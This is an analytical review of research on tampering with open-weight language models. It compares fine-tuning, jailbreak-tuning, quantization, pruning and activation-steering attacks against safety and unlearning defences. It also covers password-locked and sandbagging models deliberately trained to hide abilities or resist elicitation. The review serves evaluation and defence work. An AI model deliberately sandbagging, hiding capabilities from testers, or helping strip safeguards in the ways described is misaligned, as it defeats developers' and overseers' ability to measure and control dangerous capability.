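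| Model | Malicious average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (post-trained) | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, undefended | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the CRL defence | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The two Qwen models differ by 0.08 on the average but by only 0.04 on the worst case (0.85 and 0.89). The worst case matters more to a developer deciding whether to release one of them, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. The decision should therefore be about the same for both.

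The average is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether post-training made the model harder to tamper with. Post-trained Qwen3 models of all four sizes tested scored lower than their base versions under nearly every attack. The effect may be too small to protect anyone now, but a researcher could try to find its cause and strengthen it. The average, or better, the individual scores, would also help a company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model. It may be able to block the strongest attack and would want to know how much harm the others can do.

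The average depends on which attacks are included. Three of the malicious attacks are forms of jailbreak-tuning, so that family has more weight in the average than the embedding attack. One form, in which the jailbreak pits the model's aim of being helpful against its safety training, gave the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Full fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81. Running only the leading attack would have come close to the reported worst case for most models but understated it for the other seven.

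In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-trained models reached higher harm scores than their base versions. Hossain and colleagues looked at the separate ratings and some of the outputs, and found that both kinds of model refused about equally often after tampering, but the instruction-trained ones wrote better answers. With Qwen3, post-training seemed to produce both more refusals and worse answers to harmful requests. A single harm score combines willingness to answer with skill at answering, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that more of the safeguard survived.

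### Defences under the full attacks

TAR, the defence that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's worst case by 0.12, to about 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from formatting, because the model failed to give the letter of an answer in 22% of its responses. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the content of the answers instead, TAR's score rose only to 24%. StrongREJECT rewards specific and convincing answers, so some of the apparent gain in safety may come from the model being less capable.

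Another benchmark ranks the same defence, TAR, last of 11 models. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned each model for 500 steps and tested it every 100 steps. Its safety score was the share of hazardous-biology questions it got wrong. They multiplied this by its average score on general tests and added up the products over the whole attack. TAR had very high safety scores throughout, but so little general ability that its total was less than half that of an undefended Llama 3.1 model. The combined score suits a developer who wants a model to stay both safe and useful. It doesn't estimate a worst case, because it covers every stage of the attack, whereas an attacker can stop at the most harmful point and keep that version.

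Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On the last two models, four of the defences left the malicious average within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Their version of TAR lowered the malicious average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other models. Two more defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, and attackers could still reach a malicious average of at least 0.70.

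Those last two results also show a gap in the usefulness rule, which compares a tampered model with the same model just before the attack. If a defence has already reduced the MMLU-Pro score to 8%, the attacked model needs only about 7% to count as useful. The harm score then measures willingness to answer in a model that was of little use to anyone even before the attack.

The seven defences may also be capable of better results than they achieved here. The team mostly used the settings recommended in the original papers, which may not suit other models. One defence, designed to preserve safety during harmless fine-tuning, showed no benefit in the team's checks with either their own implementation or the original code.

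### A defence that works against a weak attack

Several of these defences were designed for a weaker attacker, so the team also tested a limited LoRA attack. It could train for at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its data was harmful. At the benchmark's usual 16 examples per step, this comes to about 20 harmful examples.

They first ran 40 trials to find the strongest version of this weak attack on each undefended model. Next, they tuned each defence's settings to minimise the harm from that attack. Finally, they searched again for the best weak and full-strength attacks on the defended model. Without this last search, they would have known only that the defence resisted the attack it was tuned against, which was a large part of the problem with TAR's original tests.

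Booster gave the best result. It trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning improves its harmful answers as little as possible. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the harm score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but on the Llama-3-8B base model it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. A simplified version of TAR lowered the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also reduced the loss of general ability caused by the defences in five of six cases.

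Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every one of these models reached at least 0.82, including the Qwen3-8B that had reached only 0.07 under the weak attack. Both figures are tested worst cases for the same model, and the difference comes from the attack budget. A developer could accurately claim that Booster protects Qwen3-8B against short fine-tuning on mostly harmless data. That protection might be useful to a company that runs a fine-tuning service, since the company can limit training length and screen out most harmful examples. It would be of very little use for an open-weight release, where nobody can limit users to 64 steps.

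### How much the choice of attacks matters

The benchmark's history shows how a stronger search can change a conclusion. In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues named the Triplet method as a leading defence. The August version, which calls the method CRL (contrastive representation learning), reports almost no benefit against malicious attacks (see the table above). CRL still helped somewhat with harmless fine-tuning, which left the defended model with an average harm score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

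Between the two versions, the team made the attacks much stronger. The direct harmful attacks now trained on 1,350 examples, whereas the English-language ones had previously used 64. Jailbreak-tuning now used only harmful examples. Previously these had made up 2% of the data, a proportion meant to avoid detection by a company screening its fine-tuning service, but someone working on their own copy of a model doesn't need to avoid detection. The longest training runs also doubled in length. These changes probably explain much of why the defence stopped looking effective, and none of them came from running more trials in the original search.

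A smaller experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supports the same conclusion. Over 70 trials of a LoRA attack, letting the search choose among additional optimizers did not produce a better attack. Increasing the harmful data from 64 to 3,000 examples raised the best harm scores from around 0.63 to around 0.7. Yet the final benchmark fixes the dataset for each attack, so its 40 trials don't cover an attacker who collects better data.

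TamperBench also has only one attack that needs no training, the embedding attack, and tests it at a single setting. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own machines can often manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

### Noise in the maximum

All of these omissions would make the tested worst case too low, but noise can make it too high. Each model's worst case is the highest of as many as 321 scores (40 trials for each of eight attacks, plus the embedding attack), and the team took that score from the search rather than from a fresh set of requests. A fresh set may be especially important for fine-tuned models, since Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning makes safety test results less consistent.

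The judge's mistakes can have a similar effect. The search selects for high scores from the judge, so it will favour settings that produce answers the judge overrates as well as settings that produce harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in prompt attacks by comparing four automatic judges with more than 6,600 human labels. Attacks that generate many responses and keep the one rated most harmful owed much of their apparent success to the judge's errors. On some kinds of response, the judges did little better than chance.

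Mu's much higher agreement figures conflict less with *A Coin Flip for Safety* than they appear to, because that paper labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already marked as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Judge errors should also affect TamperBench less than they affected those prompt attacks, because TamperBench selects among models by their average score over many requests and doesn't pick out single responses. A separate harm test, JailbreakBench, gave similar results to StrongREJECT on the tampered models.

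Noise probably doesn't explain why every model passed 0.74. But it could easily explain a difference of 0.04, like the one between the two Qwen3-4B models' worst cases. The difference is in the same direction across the Qwen3 sizes, which is better evidence that it is real than the gap at any one size.

### Larger models and more dangerous ones

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a statement about the research, describes the 21 models as leading ones. They are popular, but the largest has 8 billion parameters, less than 1% of the size of a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hossain and colleagues did run a preliminary test on two bigger models, using 30 trials per attack:

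| Attack | Larger model | Smaller model of the same family |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful LoRA | Qwen3-32B: 0.86 | Qwen3-8B: 0.81 |
| Harmful LoRA | Llama-3-70B-Instruct: 0.93 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: 0.83 |
| Jailbreak-tuning | Qwen3-32B: 0.88 | Qwen3-8B: 0.89 |

The LoRA attacks on the larger models used only 64 harmful examples, so the true worst cases could well be higher. The results give no sign that size protects a model against tampering. They cover only two models and at most two attacks each, and do not show what would happen with models of hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

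An 8-billion-parameter model and a much more capable one could also both get a harm score of around 0.9, even if only the second could give real help with a weapon or a cyberattack. StrongREJECT doesn't rate accuracy separately, and the judge may not notice errors in a technical answer that is convincing and fully compliant. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* measured dangerous abilities more directly in models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, and found that removing the safeguards exposed substantially more dangerous capability in the larger ones. For a release decision, TamperBench's worst case is therefore best read as an estimate of how completely an attacker can remove refusals, not of what the model can do without them.

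For the same reason, the benchmark's results don't apply to defences that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model altogether, which the team left for later work. After fine-tuning, a model without the knowledge might answer every request in confident detail and receive a high harm score, even though much of that detail was wrong.

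## Using fine-tuning attacks to anticipate attacks nobody has tried

TamperBench searches for the best settings of the attacks on its list, so it can't cover methods nobody has invented. Che and colleagues tried to anticipate such methods by attacking models more severely than the unknown attacker could. More ambitiously, they aimed to use fine-tuning to estimate what users could achieve by prompting, including with prompts nobody has written. A company that keeps a model's weights secret can still fine-tune its own copy, and if fine-tuning reliably draws out at least as much harmful ability as any prompt, the company gets a cautious estimate. For an open-weight model, the same experiment measures a threat directly, because attackers can fine-tune the weights themselves.

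### Testing under more stress than use will bring

Engineers express the extra strength of a structure as a safety factor. A structure with a factor of 2 can bear twice the greatest load expected in use. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, explains that the extra strength allows for heavier loads and weaker materials than the engineers expected. It also allows for mistakes in their theory and for unknown kinds of failure, whose probability they can't meaningfully estimate.

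A safety factor usually covers only one way of failing. A steel part may need one factor against bending permanently and another against fatigue, the slow cracking that repeated loads cause. A part that meets the first requirement can still fail the second. Similarly, a model might withstand severe fine-tuning but fail when a prompt exploits some other weakness.

Toxicologists have similar problems with safety factors, according to *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006), which Che and colleagues cite for the principle. Toxicology is closer to this case because toxicologists test on animals to learn about people. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes the usual calculation. Toxicologists take the highest dose that had no observed adverse effect in animals, divide it by 10 for the difference between species, and often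 divide by 10 again for unusually sensitive people. Clausen and Cantwell regard such rules as methods for making decisions with incomplete data, and they note that the factors are based partly on what has worked in the past.

Fine-tuning corresponds to the animal study here, but it has no such track record, and nobody has settled how large the margin should be. Developers may soon need an answer because the European code asks them to judge risks against tiers with built-in safety margins, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

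### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight methods to make it unlearn dual-use biology knowledge, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications. They saved eight versions of the model at even intervals during each method's training. The TAR team's own release brought the total to 65 models.

TAR and RepNoise were two of the eight methods. Gradient difference (GradDiff) raises the model's prediction error on hazardous text. RMU pushes the model's activations on such text towards a random direction, and RMU+LAT also trains the model to withstand deliberate disturbances of its activations. Representation rerouting (RR) turns the activations in directions unrelated to the original ones. ELM trains the model to write as if it didn't know the hazardous subject, and PB&J removes the parts of the activations that matter most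 for hazardous text.

The team measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. They measured general ability with two multiple-choice tests and a test of written answers, which counted for half. An unlearning score combined the two:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP score − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP score − score from guessing).

RR lowered the WMDP score by 44 points, from 70% to 26%, and lowered general ability by about 1 point. Guessing would score 25%, which is 45 points below the original score, so RR's unlearning score is (44 − 1) / 45, or 0.96. TAR lowered the WMDP score by 42 points but also lowered general ability by 38, so its unlearning score is (42 − 38) / 45, or 0.09.

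Five of the eleven attacks used prompts. Two of these searched for effective words using the model's gradients, which measure how changes in the input would affect the output. A third favoured text that the model scored as natural, a fourth had another language model propose and refine the wording, and in the fifth the researchers wrote the prompt by hand. Each of these attacks had to add the same text to every question, because a prompt tailored to one question might push the model towards the right letter without drawing out any knowledge.

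Two of the six tampering attacks disturbed the model's internal activations, and one pruned 15% of its weights. The other three were LoRA fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text, LoRA fine-tuning on biology papers, and full fine-tuning on biology papers.

### How far fine-tuning exceeded prompting

The table shows WMDP biology scores for the version of each model with the highest unlearning score.

| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
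|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

A tester who tried only the five prompt attacks on the RR model would have concluded that the knowledge was almost entirely gone, but tampering brought nearly all of it back. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology papers matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. The best of five results is more likely to be high by chance than the best of two, so the comparison if anything favoured the prompts.

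Fine-tuning also needed far fewer passes through the model, 1 to 16 by the team's count, compared with at least 2,560 for each gradient-guided prompt search. The team reports that every method that preserved general ability lost more than 30 points of its protection within 16 training steps. The appendix lists some runs of 25 and 50 steps, so the limit of 16 may not hold for every attack. But a single step on 64 biology examples that the dataset's makers class as non-hazardous raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

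TAR's 36%, which looks like an exception, is the worst case found in tests with a very small attack budget. When Qi and colleagues retested the TAR team's release with attacks of 1,000 steps, they got more than 60%. Che and colleagues themselves give TAR little credit for its resistance, because the model could hardly write fluently.

They repeated the comparison on nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that others had built, this time measuring compliance with harmful requests. The nine were Meta's original, seven with further refusal training, and one fine-tuned to comply with every request. Fine-tuning elicited more compliance than the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine.

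The paper's results show that the method over-estimates a model's vulnerability, and Casper (2025) describes it that way in his talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*. In one place, however, the paper says the method over-estimates "robustness".

Most of these estimates are so cautious that they hardly separate good defences from bad ones. For seven of the eight methods in the table, tampering took the score to between 57% and 71%, while the best prompts reached only 27% to 39%. A company could have set an upper bound above all eight prompt results without any fine-tuning, by assuming that unlearning had done nothing and the score was still 70%. Fine-tuning improves on that assumption only when a defence withstands it, and no defence here both withstood it and left the model useful. Casper argues that resistance to brief fine-tuning could become the basis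 of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for closed models, but that would need much better defences than these.

### Predicting which models are weakest

A company comparing several defences for a closed model wants to know which will do best against new prompts. It needs a test whose results rise and fall with those of prompt attacks, even if its results aren't higher. Che and colleagues looked for such relationships in the results of running each of the 11 attacks on each of the 65 models.

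They first used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that could approximately reproduce the whole grid. Three such components explained 89% of the variation in attack success, compared with about 27% if the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable. The team concluded that different attacks exploit related weaknesses.

The 89% may be due in large part to differences in scale, though. As the paper describes it, the analysis centred the scores and weighted the models by their unlearning scores, but did not put the attacks on a common scale. Suppose two fine-tuning attacks have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, the other nine attacks have one of 3 points, and all eleven are uncorrelated. Three components would still explain 86% of the variation, because the two fine-tuning attacks account for most of it. The equivalent figure for the nine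 refusal models was 96%, but an analysis of nine models can have at most eight components.

Correlations, which don't depend on scale, were more mixed. The prompt attacks' results correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97. The tampering attacks' results correlated more weakly and less consistently, both with one another and with those of the prompt attacks. LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers differed from each other more than the prompt attacks differed from the attacks on activations. The evidence for a shared weakness is therefore good for prompt attacks but much less clear for the fine-tuning attacks that gave the highest scores.

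The best predictors of prompt attacks were milder attacks: pruning, fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text, and the two attacks on activations. All four tended to succeed on the models where prompts succeeded. Only pruning and fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text also clearly tended to succeed on the same models as an attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. That attack was a fair stand-in for an unforeseen method because only some of the paper's authors, who were affiliated with the institute, knew how it worked.

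The team also asked whether tampering results help a tester who already has prompt results. They used linear regressions to predict how well the most successful prompt attack would do on each model, holding out all the models from one unlearning method at a time. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83, or from about 59% to 69% of the variation explained.

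Some of that gain comes from having more combinations to choose from, because each figure describes the best set of predictors the team found. With five prompt attacks available at a time, there are five possible sets of four. Adding six tampering attacks raises the number of possible sets to 330, including the original five, so the best result could hardly get worse. Che and colleagues point out that the best sets of three all contained at least one tampering attack, but ten in every eleven possible sets of three contain one.

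The true benefit could be larger, according to the paper, because the two strongest prompt attacks in the experiment closely resemble each other. This makes results from some prompt attacks unusually good at predicting results from others, and a new attack might resemble neither of the two. In a separate analysis, tampering attacks did not improve predictions of the average prompt attack. On a different task, the institute's own test of dual-use biology, most tampering results added hardly anything to predictions based on the models' ordinary WMDP scores.

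### Why the margin is not an upper bound

Let *P* be the best result from the prompts that testers tried, *W* the best result that any prompt within the budget could produce, and *F* the best result from their fine-tuning runs. The company wants to know whether *F* ≥ *W*. Che and colleagues observed that *F* ≥ *P* on almost every model. But *P* is only a lower bound on *W*, so *W* may be higher than both *P* and *F*. For the RR model, *P* is 28% and *F* is 66%, which doesn't rule out a prompt that reaches 70%.

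The true worst case under tampering is at least as high as *W*, but *F* comes from a few short runs and may fall well below it.

Attacks outside the original five provide the most informative evidence. Against the institute's attack, the better fine-tuning result was at least as high on 60 of the 65 models, leaving five exceptions, up from one. On the refusal models, tampering did not generally exceed Cascade, a multi-turn attack by the testing company Haize Labs, though models more vulnerable to tampering also tended to be more vulnerable to Cascade. The tampering test was harsher than Cascade in that it altered the model, but milder in that the tampered model had to answer in a single turn. Testers could remove the second difference by also holding long conversations with the fine-tuned model.

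Two other exceptions involved models without much of a safeguard to remove. A prompt raised the original Llama model to 75%, while tampering reached only 71%. On the refusal test, prompts beat tampering only on the version that already complied with everything. Fine-tuning may beat prompting mainly because it undoes suppression. If so, its advantage might not carry over to a model that never learned the dangerous material. A prompt can give such a model the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them well once the prompt contained a text with the answers.

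The 65 models are also much weaker evidence than 65 unrelated ones would be, because they all come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs. If each unlearning method counted as one independent trial, even eight successes out of eight would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. A pattern across these models may also be partly specific to Llama. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) supports this possibility. Across 20 open-weight models, it found that the similarity between two models strongly predicted whether a prompt attack on one would work on the other.

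Che and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning and prompting may work through different mechanisms. If they do, developers who use fine-tuning as their test could unintentionally make it less informative by training models to resist it, because that training would lower *F* but might not lower *W*. The gap between *F* and *P* already varies widely between defences. In the table, it is 38 points for RR and only 7 for TAR, whose designers trained it specifically against fine-tuning.

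### Which kinds of tampering a test needs

Kuo and colleagues found that defences built to resist fine-tuning can fail against simpler attacks of another kind. Tests of open-weight models therefore need to include more than fine-tuning, but there is little evidence about other kinds of tampering. Besides pruning, merging and quantization, Casper and colleagues list distillation, attacks on activations and the planting of hidden triggers. They say that researchers have not studied any of these changes adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training. Developers also seldom report tampering tests. In October 2025, Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released that year, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss had documented tampering tests.

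Quantization is probably the easiest to add. Many people quantize models just to run them on cheaper hardware, and doing so can accidentally undo unlearning. Suppose a weight of 0.42 becomes 0.44 during unlearning. If the smaller format can store only multiples of 0.1, both numbers become 0.4 and the change disappears. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that when an unlearning method makes only small changes spread over many weights, the quantized model can be nearly indistinguishable from the original. It proposes concentrating the changes in selected layers so that more of them survive rounding.

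Some newer unlearning methods survive quantization. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearned models scored about as low on WMDP's hazardous questions at 8-bit and 4-bit precision as they did before quantization. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit storage added about 9 points to a model's measured knowledge of news articles it was supposed to forget, but took about 5 points off its knowledge of books. Only a few precision levels are common, so testers could try them all, which is impossible with fine-tuning datasets.

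Pruning can take nearly as little compute, but its effect depends on how many weights are removed. Che and colleagues removed 15%. *TRACE* (2026) includes results for removing up to 50% from a Llama 2 model that was supposed to have unlearned certain texts. At 50%, without any retraining, the model's perplexity on those texts, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, fell from 16.07 to 5.07. Removing that many weights may also damage general ability, so testers would need to apply a usefulness constraint.

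Merging and distillation both bring in a second model, which makes their strength harder to limit. In merging, the second model may have no safeguards. In distillation, the released model can be either the teacher or the student. If it is the teacher, the new model may not inherit whatever made the released weights hard to fine-tune. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes using an open model as the student and training it on the outputs of successive closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack became more effective with each new release. A worst-case estimate can therefore go out of date when a new closed model is released, even if the attack method and the open model stay the same.

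Attacks on activations can expose weaknesses that fine-tuning misses, but TamperBench includes only one such attack. In Che and colleagues' experiments, these attacks were usually weaker than fine-tuning, but most of the defences tested weren't designed to resist fine-tuning. Activation attacks could be stronger than fine-tuning against a defence that is designed to resist it.

Tests may need to include several fine-tuning attacks that use different data, because a test with only one kind of data would favour one family of defences. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Methods that push the model's outputs away from the original's were generally better at resisting fine-tuning on the forgotten material, while methods that disrupt activations were better at resisting fine-tuning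 on unrelated tasks.

The two studies differ on which fine-tuning data best predicts prompt attacks. Fan and colleagues found that resistance to prompts was more closely related to resistance to fine-tuning on the forgotten material, whereas Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text was one of the better predictors. Both teams used the same base model, so that can't explain the difference. The way they measured results might, because Che and colleagues scored only multiple-choice answers, while Fan and colleagues also examined what the models wrote. Until this is resolved, testers have reason to use both kinds of data.

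Testers with limited computing power will want to drop redundant attacks. For a worst-case estimate, an attack is redundant only if another attack does at least as well on every model of interest. Correlation is a poor guide to this. If one attack raises three models' scores by 2, 4 and 6 points and another raises them by 10, 20 and 30, the two are perfectly correlated, but dropping the second would lower the highest increase from 30 points to 6. The correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 between prompt attacks therefore suggest only that one or two of the five would rank models about as well as all five.

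By that standard, the two fine-tuning attacks on biology papers made all five prompt attacks redundant on 64 of the 65 unlearned models. Using only those two attacks on the refusal models would have missed Cascade's stronger results, so attacks that are redundant for one type of safeguard may not be redundant for another.

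## Checking an attack's strength on models whose hidden ability is known

In Che and colleagues' experiments, even the best tampering attack on the RMU model left its hazardous-biology score 13 points below the original. Nobody can tell whether the model lost the missing knowledge or the attack failed to recover it. Testers could settle this if they knew in advance how much ability the model still had.

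Researchers can check an attack's strength on a password-locked model, which is trained to show an ability only when a password appears in the prompt. They measure the full ability with the password, then see how much of it the attack recovers without the password. *Password-locked models*, an early post from the research group Redwood Research, proposed using such models to check how well evaluations work on models that "aren't trying".

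### Building the models and scoring recovery

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built locked models for four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering general-knowledge questions from the MMLU test. They trained open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and weak answers otherwise. The strong answers usually came from a version of the same model fine-tuned for the task, and the weak ones came from a much weaker model, often one with only 1 billion parameters. The default password was the harmless-looking sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples contained some other odd sentence, so that the model would learn to respond only to the password.

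Let *L* be the locked model's score without the password, *U* its score with the password, and *A* its score after an attack that doesn't use the password. The recovery score is

(*A* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*),

which is 0 if the attack recovers nothing and 1 if it recovers everything the password reveals.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports how much hidden ability different attacks recovered from eleven password-locked models. The locked Llama-3-8B scored 82 percentage points higher on school science questions with the password than without it. Fine-tuning recovered 92% of that gap on average, or about 75 points. Adding random noise to the weights recovered 1%, or less than one point. A tester without the password who tried only noise would have thought the model knew very little science.

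Recovery can also exceed 100%. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, trained a model called Oak to underperform on a set of hacking challenges. The password raised Oak's score by 13 points, but fine-tuning on a single demonstration raised it by about 36, a recovery score of roughly 280%. The demonstration may have taught the model something new, or Oak may have been below its best even with the password. The team also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the same challenges, which favours lucky results. *U* measures the ability the password reveals, and the model may be capable of more.

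Small gaps also make the score unreliable. A 5-point error in *A* changes the recovery score by 6 percentage points if the gap is 82 points, and by 38 if the gap is 13.

### What a few demonstrations recovered

Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden ability in code and mathematics by fine-tuning on one good demonstration, repeated many times. On MMLU, they needed a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest this is because an MMLU answer is a single letter, so each demonstration carries less information and is easier to memorise. Training on one subject area usually unlocked the others, even when each area had its own password.

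Recovery was less complete when the demonstrations were poor or hard for the model to imitate. On the bug-explanation task, a model fine-tuned on the reference explanations scored well below its score with the password. Fine-tuning on explanations written by the strong version of the same model closed the gap, so the shortfall came from the data rather than from too little training. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B itself but often remained far below their own full ability, however many demonstrations they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of real evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Such evaluations may underestimate a model that is more capable than the one that wrote the demonstrations.

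They also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where testers have no good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, and the team trained it on 64 of its best answers, repeating the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the ability in code and bug explanation. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a system so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. When the locked model imitated random text instead, it produced no useful answers to train on.

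### Harder locks and a dispute about steering

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared more kinds of attack and added a model meant to be harder to unlock. Le and colleagues describe the study as a comparison of prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. The harder model combined a password lock with circuit-breaking, the same rerouting technique as the RR method in Che and colleagues' study. Without the password, both its answers and its internal activations changed. Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden ability but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked for code, and they recommended fine-tuning.

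Le and colleagues dispute the finding on steering. Steering usually adds a fixed amount to the activations along some direction, whereas their method sets the activations' position along that direction to the value it has when the model answers honestly. In one small model, this position was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position was about 61% of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one, or around +31, and then rose sharply. Adding too little to reach that threshold therefore has very little effect. With the new method, steering recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap on all eleven of their models, about the same as fine-tuning. It also recovered 94% and 99% on two of the password-locked models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, but only 44% on a third.

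The comparison favours steering in one respect, because Le and colleagues took the honest values from the model running with its password, which an outside tester wouldn't have. In a test on hazardous knowledge, a version of steering that never used the password recovered only about 28%. Their results show that a poor implementation can make a whole type of attack look useless, but they don't show that a tester without the password could match fine-tuning by steering.

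Fine-tuning has not always outperformed other attacks either. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) attacked four of the released models, all based on Mistral. The table gives plain accuracy after each attack, and the last three columns are averages over five runs.

| Locked model | Starting the model's reply for it | Five worked examples in the prompt | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Training a few selected components |
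|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57% | 58% | 39% | 28% | 52% |
| Password-locked, instruction-trained | 50% | 51% | 21% | 18% | 52% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 61% | 27% | 55% | 58% | 57% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-trained | 25% | 28% | 34% | 29% | 39% |

No attack was best on all four models. On the password-locked models, two simple prompts did far better than LoRA or full fine-tuning, the reverse of what Che and colleagues found on nearly all their unlearned models. Training could clearly reach the ability, since adjusting a few components recovered much more of it than full fine-tuning did. The number of demonstrations may explain the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used between four and sixteen in their experiments on models merely told to underperform, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred on multiple-choice questions. The results also varied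 a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for full fine-tuning on the first model, so the averages understate what the best run can do.

Le and colleagues got a more worrying result when they applied circuit-breaking to a model of their own. With the password, the model stayed within 4 points of its original accuracy, so the ability was intact. But their steering method recovered none of it, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. A tester without the password could easily have concluded that the ability was gone.

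The same study found a large difference between scoring methods on a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers scored only which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% once they required coherent answers. A usefulness constraint would have caught the incoherence that multiple-choice scoring alone missed.

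### When reinforcement learning or indirect training fails

Reinforcement learning can strengthen good answers only if the model sometimes produces them. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid good answers on chosen tasks, to test whether this would block attempts to recover the ability. One 14-billion-parameter model passed about 65% of coding tests normally and about 20% when a trigger was present. Reinforcement learning barely changed the lower figure, but it doubled or tripled the score of a more lightly locked version.

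A similar experiment tested hazardous biology with a search tool, imitating the set-up that Wallace and colleagues used at OpenAI to estimate the worst case for an open-weight model. The unlocked model improved with reinforcement learning, but the locked model got worse on questions that carried the trigger, even though the training rewarded correct answers.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations reversed both locks, in 10 steps for biology and about 100 for coding, where the team used only the good demonstrations from a smaller model. The biology demonstrations were full examples of correct behaviour, which real testers may not have, and Jang and colleagues present the result as a basic check. Still, people who download a model can use either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a test that relies on reinforcement learning alone could miss an ability that a short run of ordinary fine-tuning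 would bring out.

The training data also has to match the hidden ability closely. Taylor and colleagues made two models that underperformed, and a single demonstration of the test task restored full performance in both. For the model that underperformed across many tasks, demonstrations of one task usually improved performance on the others. For Oak, which underperformed only on the hacking challenges, demonstrations of other tasks did almost nothing. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't restore performance in either, although it had worked in some earlier studies, where the training data was often closer to the test. A developer who removes refusals from an open-weight model and then measures its hacking skill could therefore get a score that is too low.

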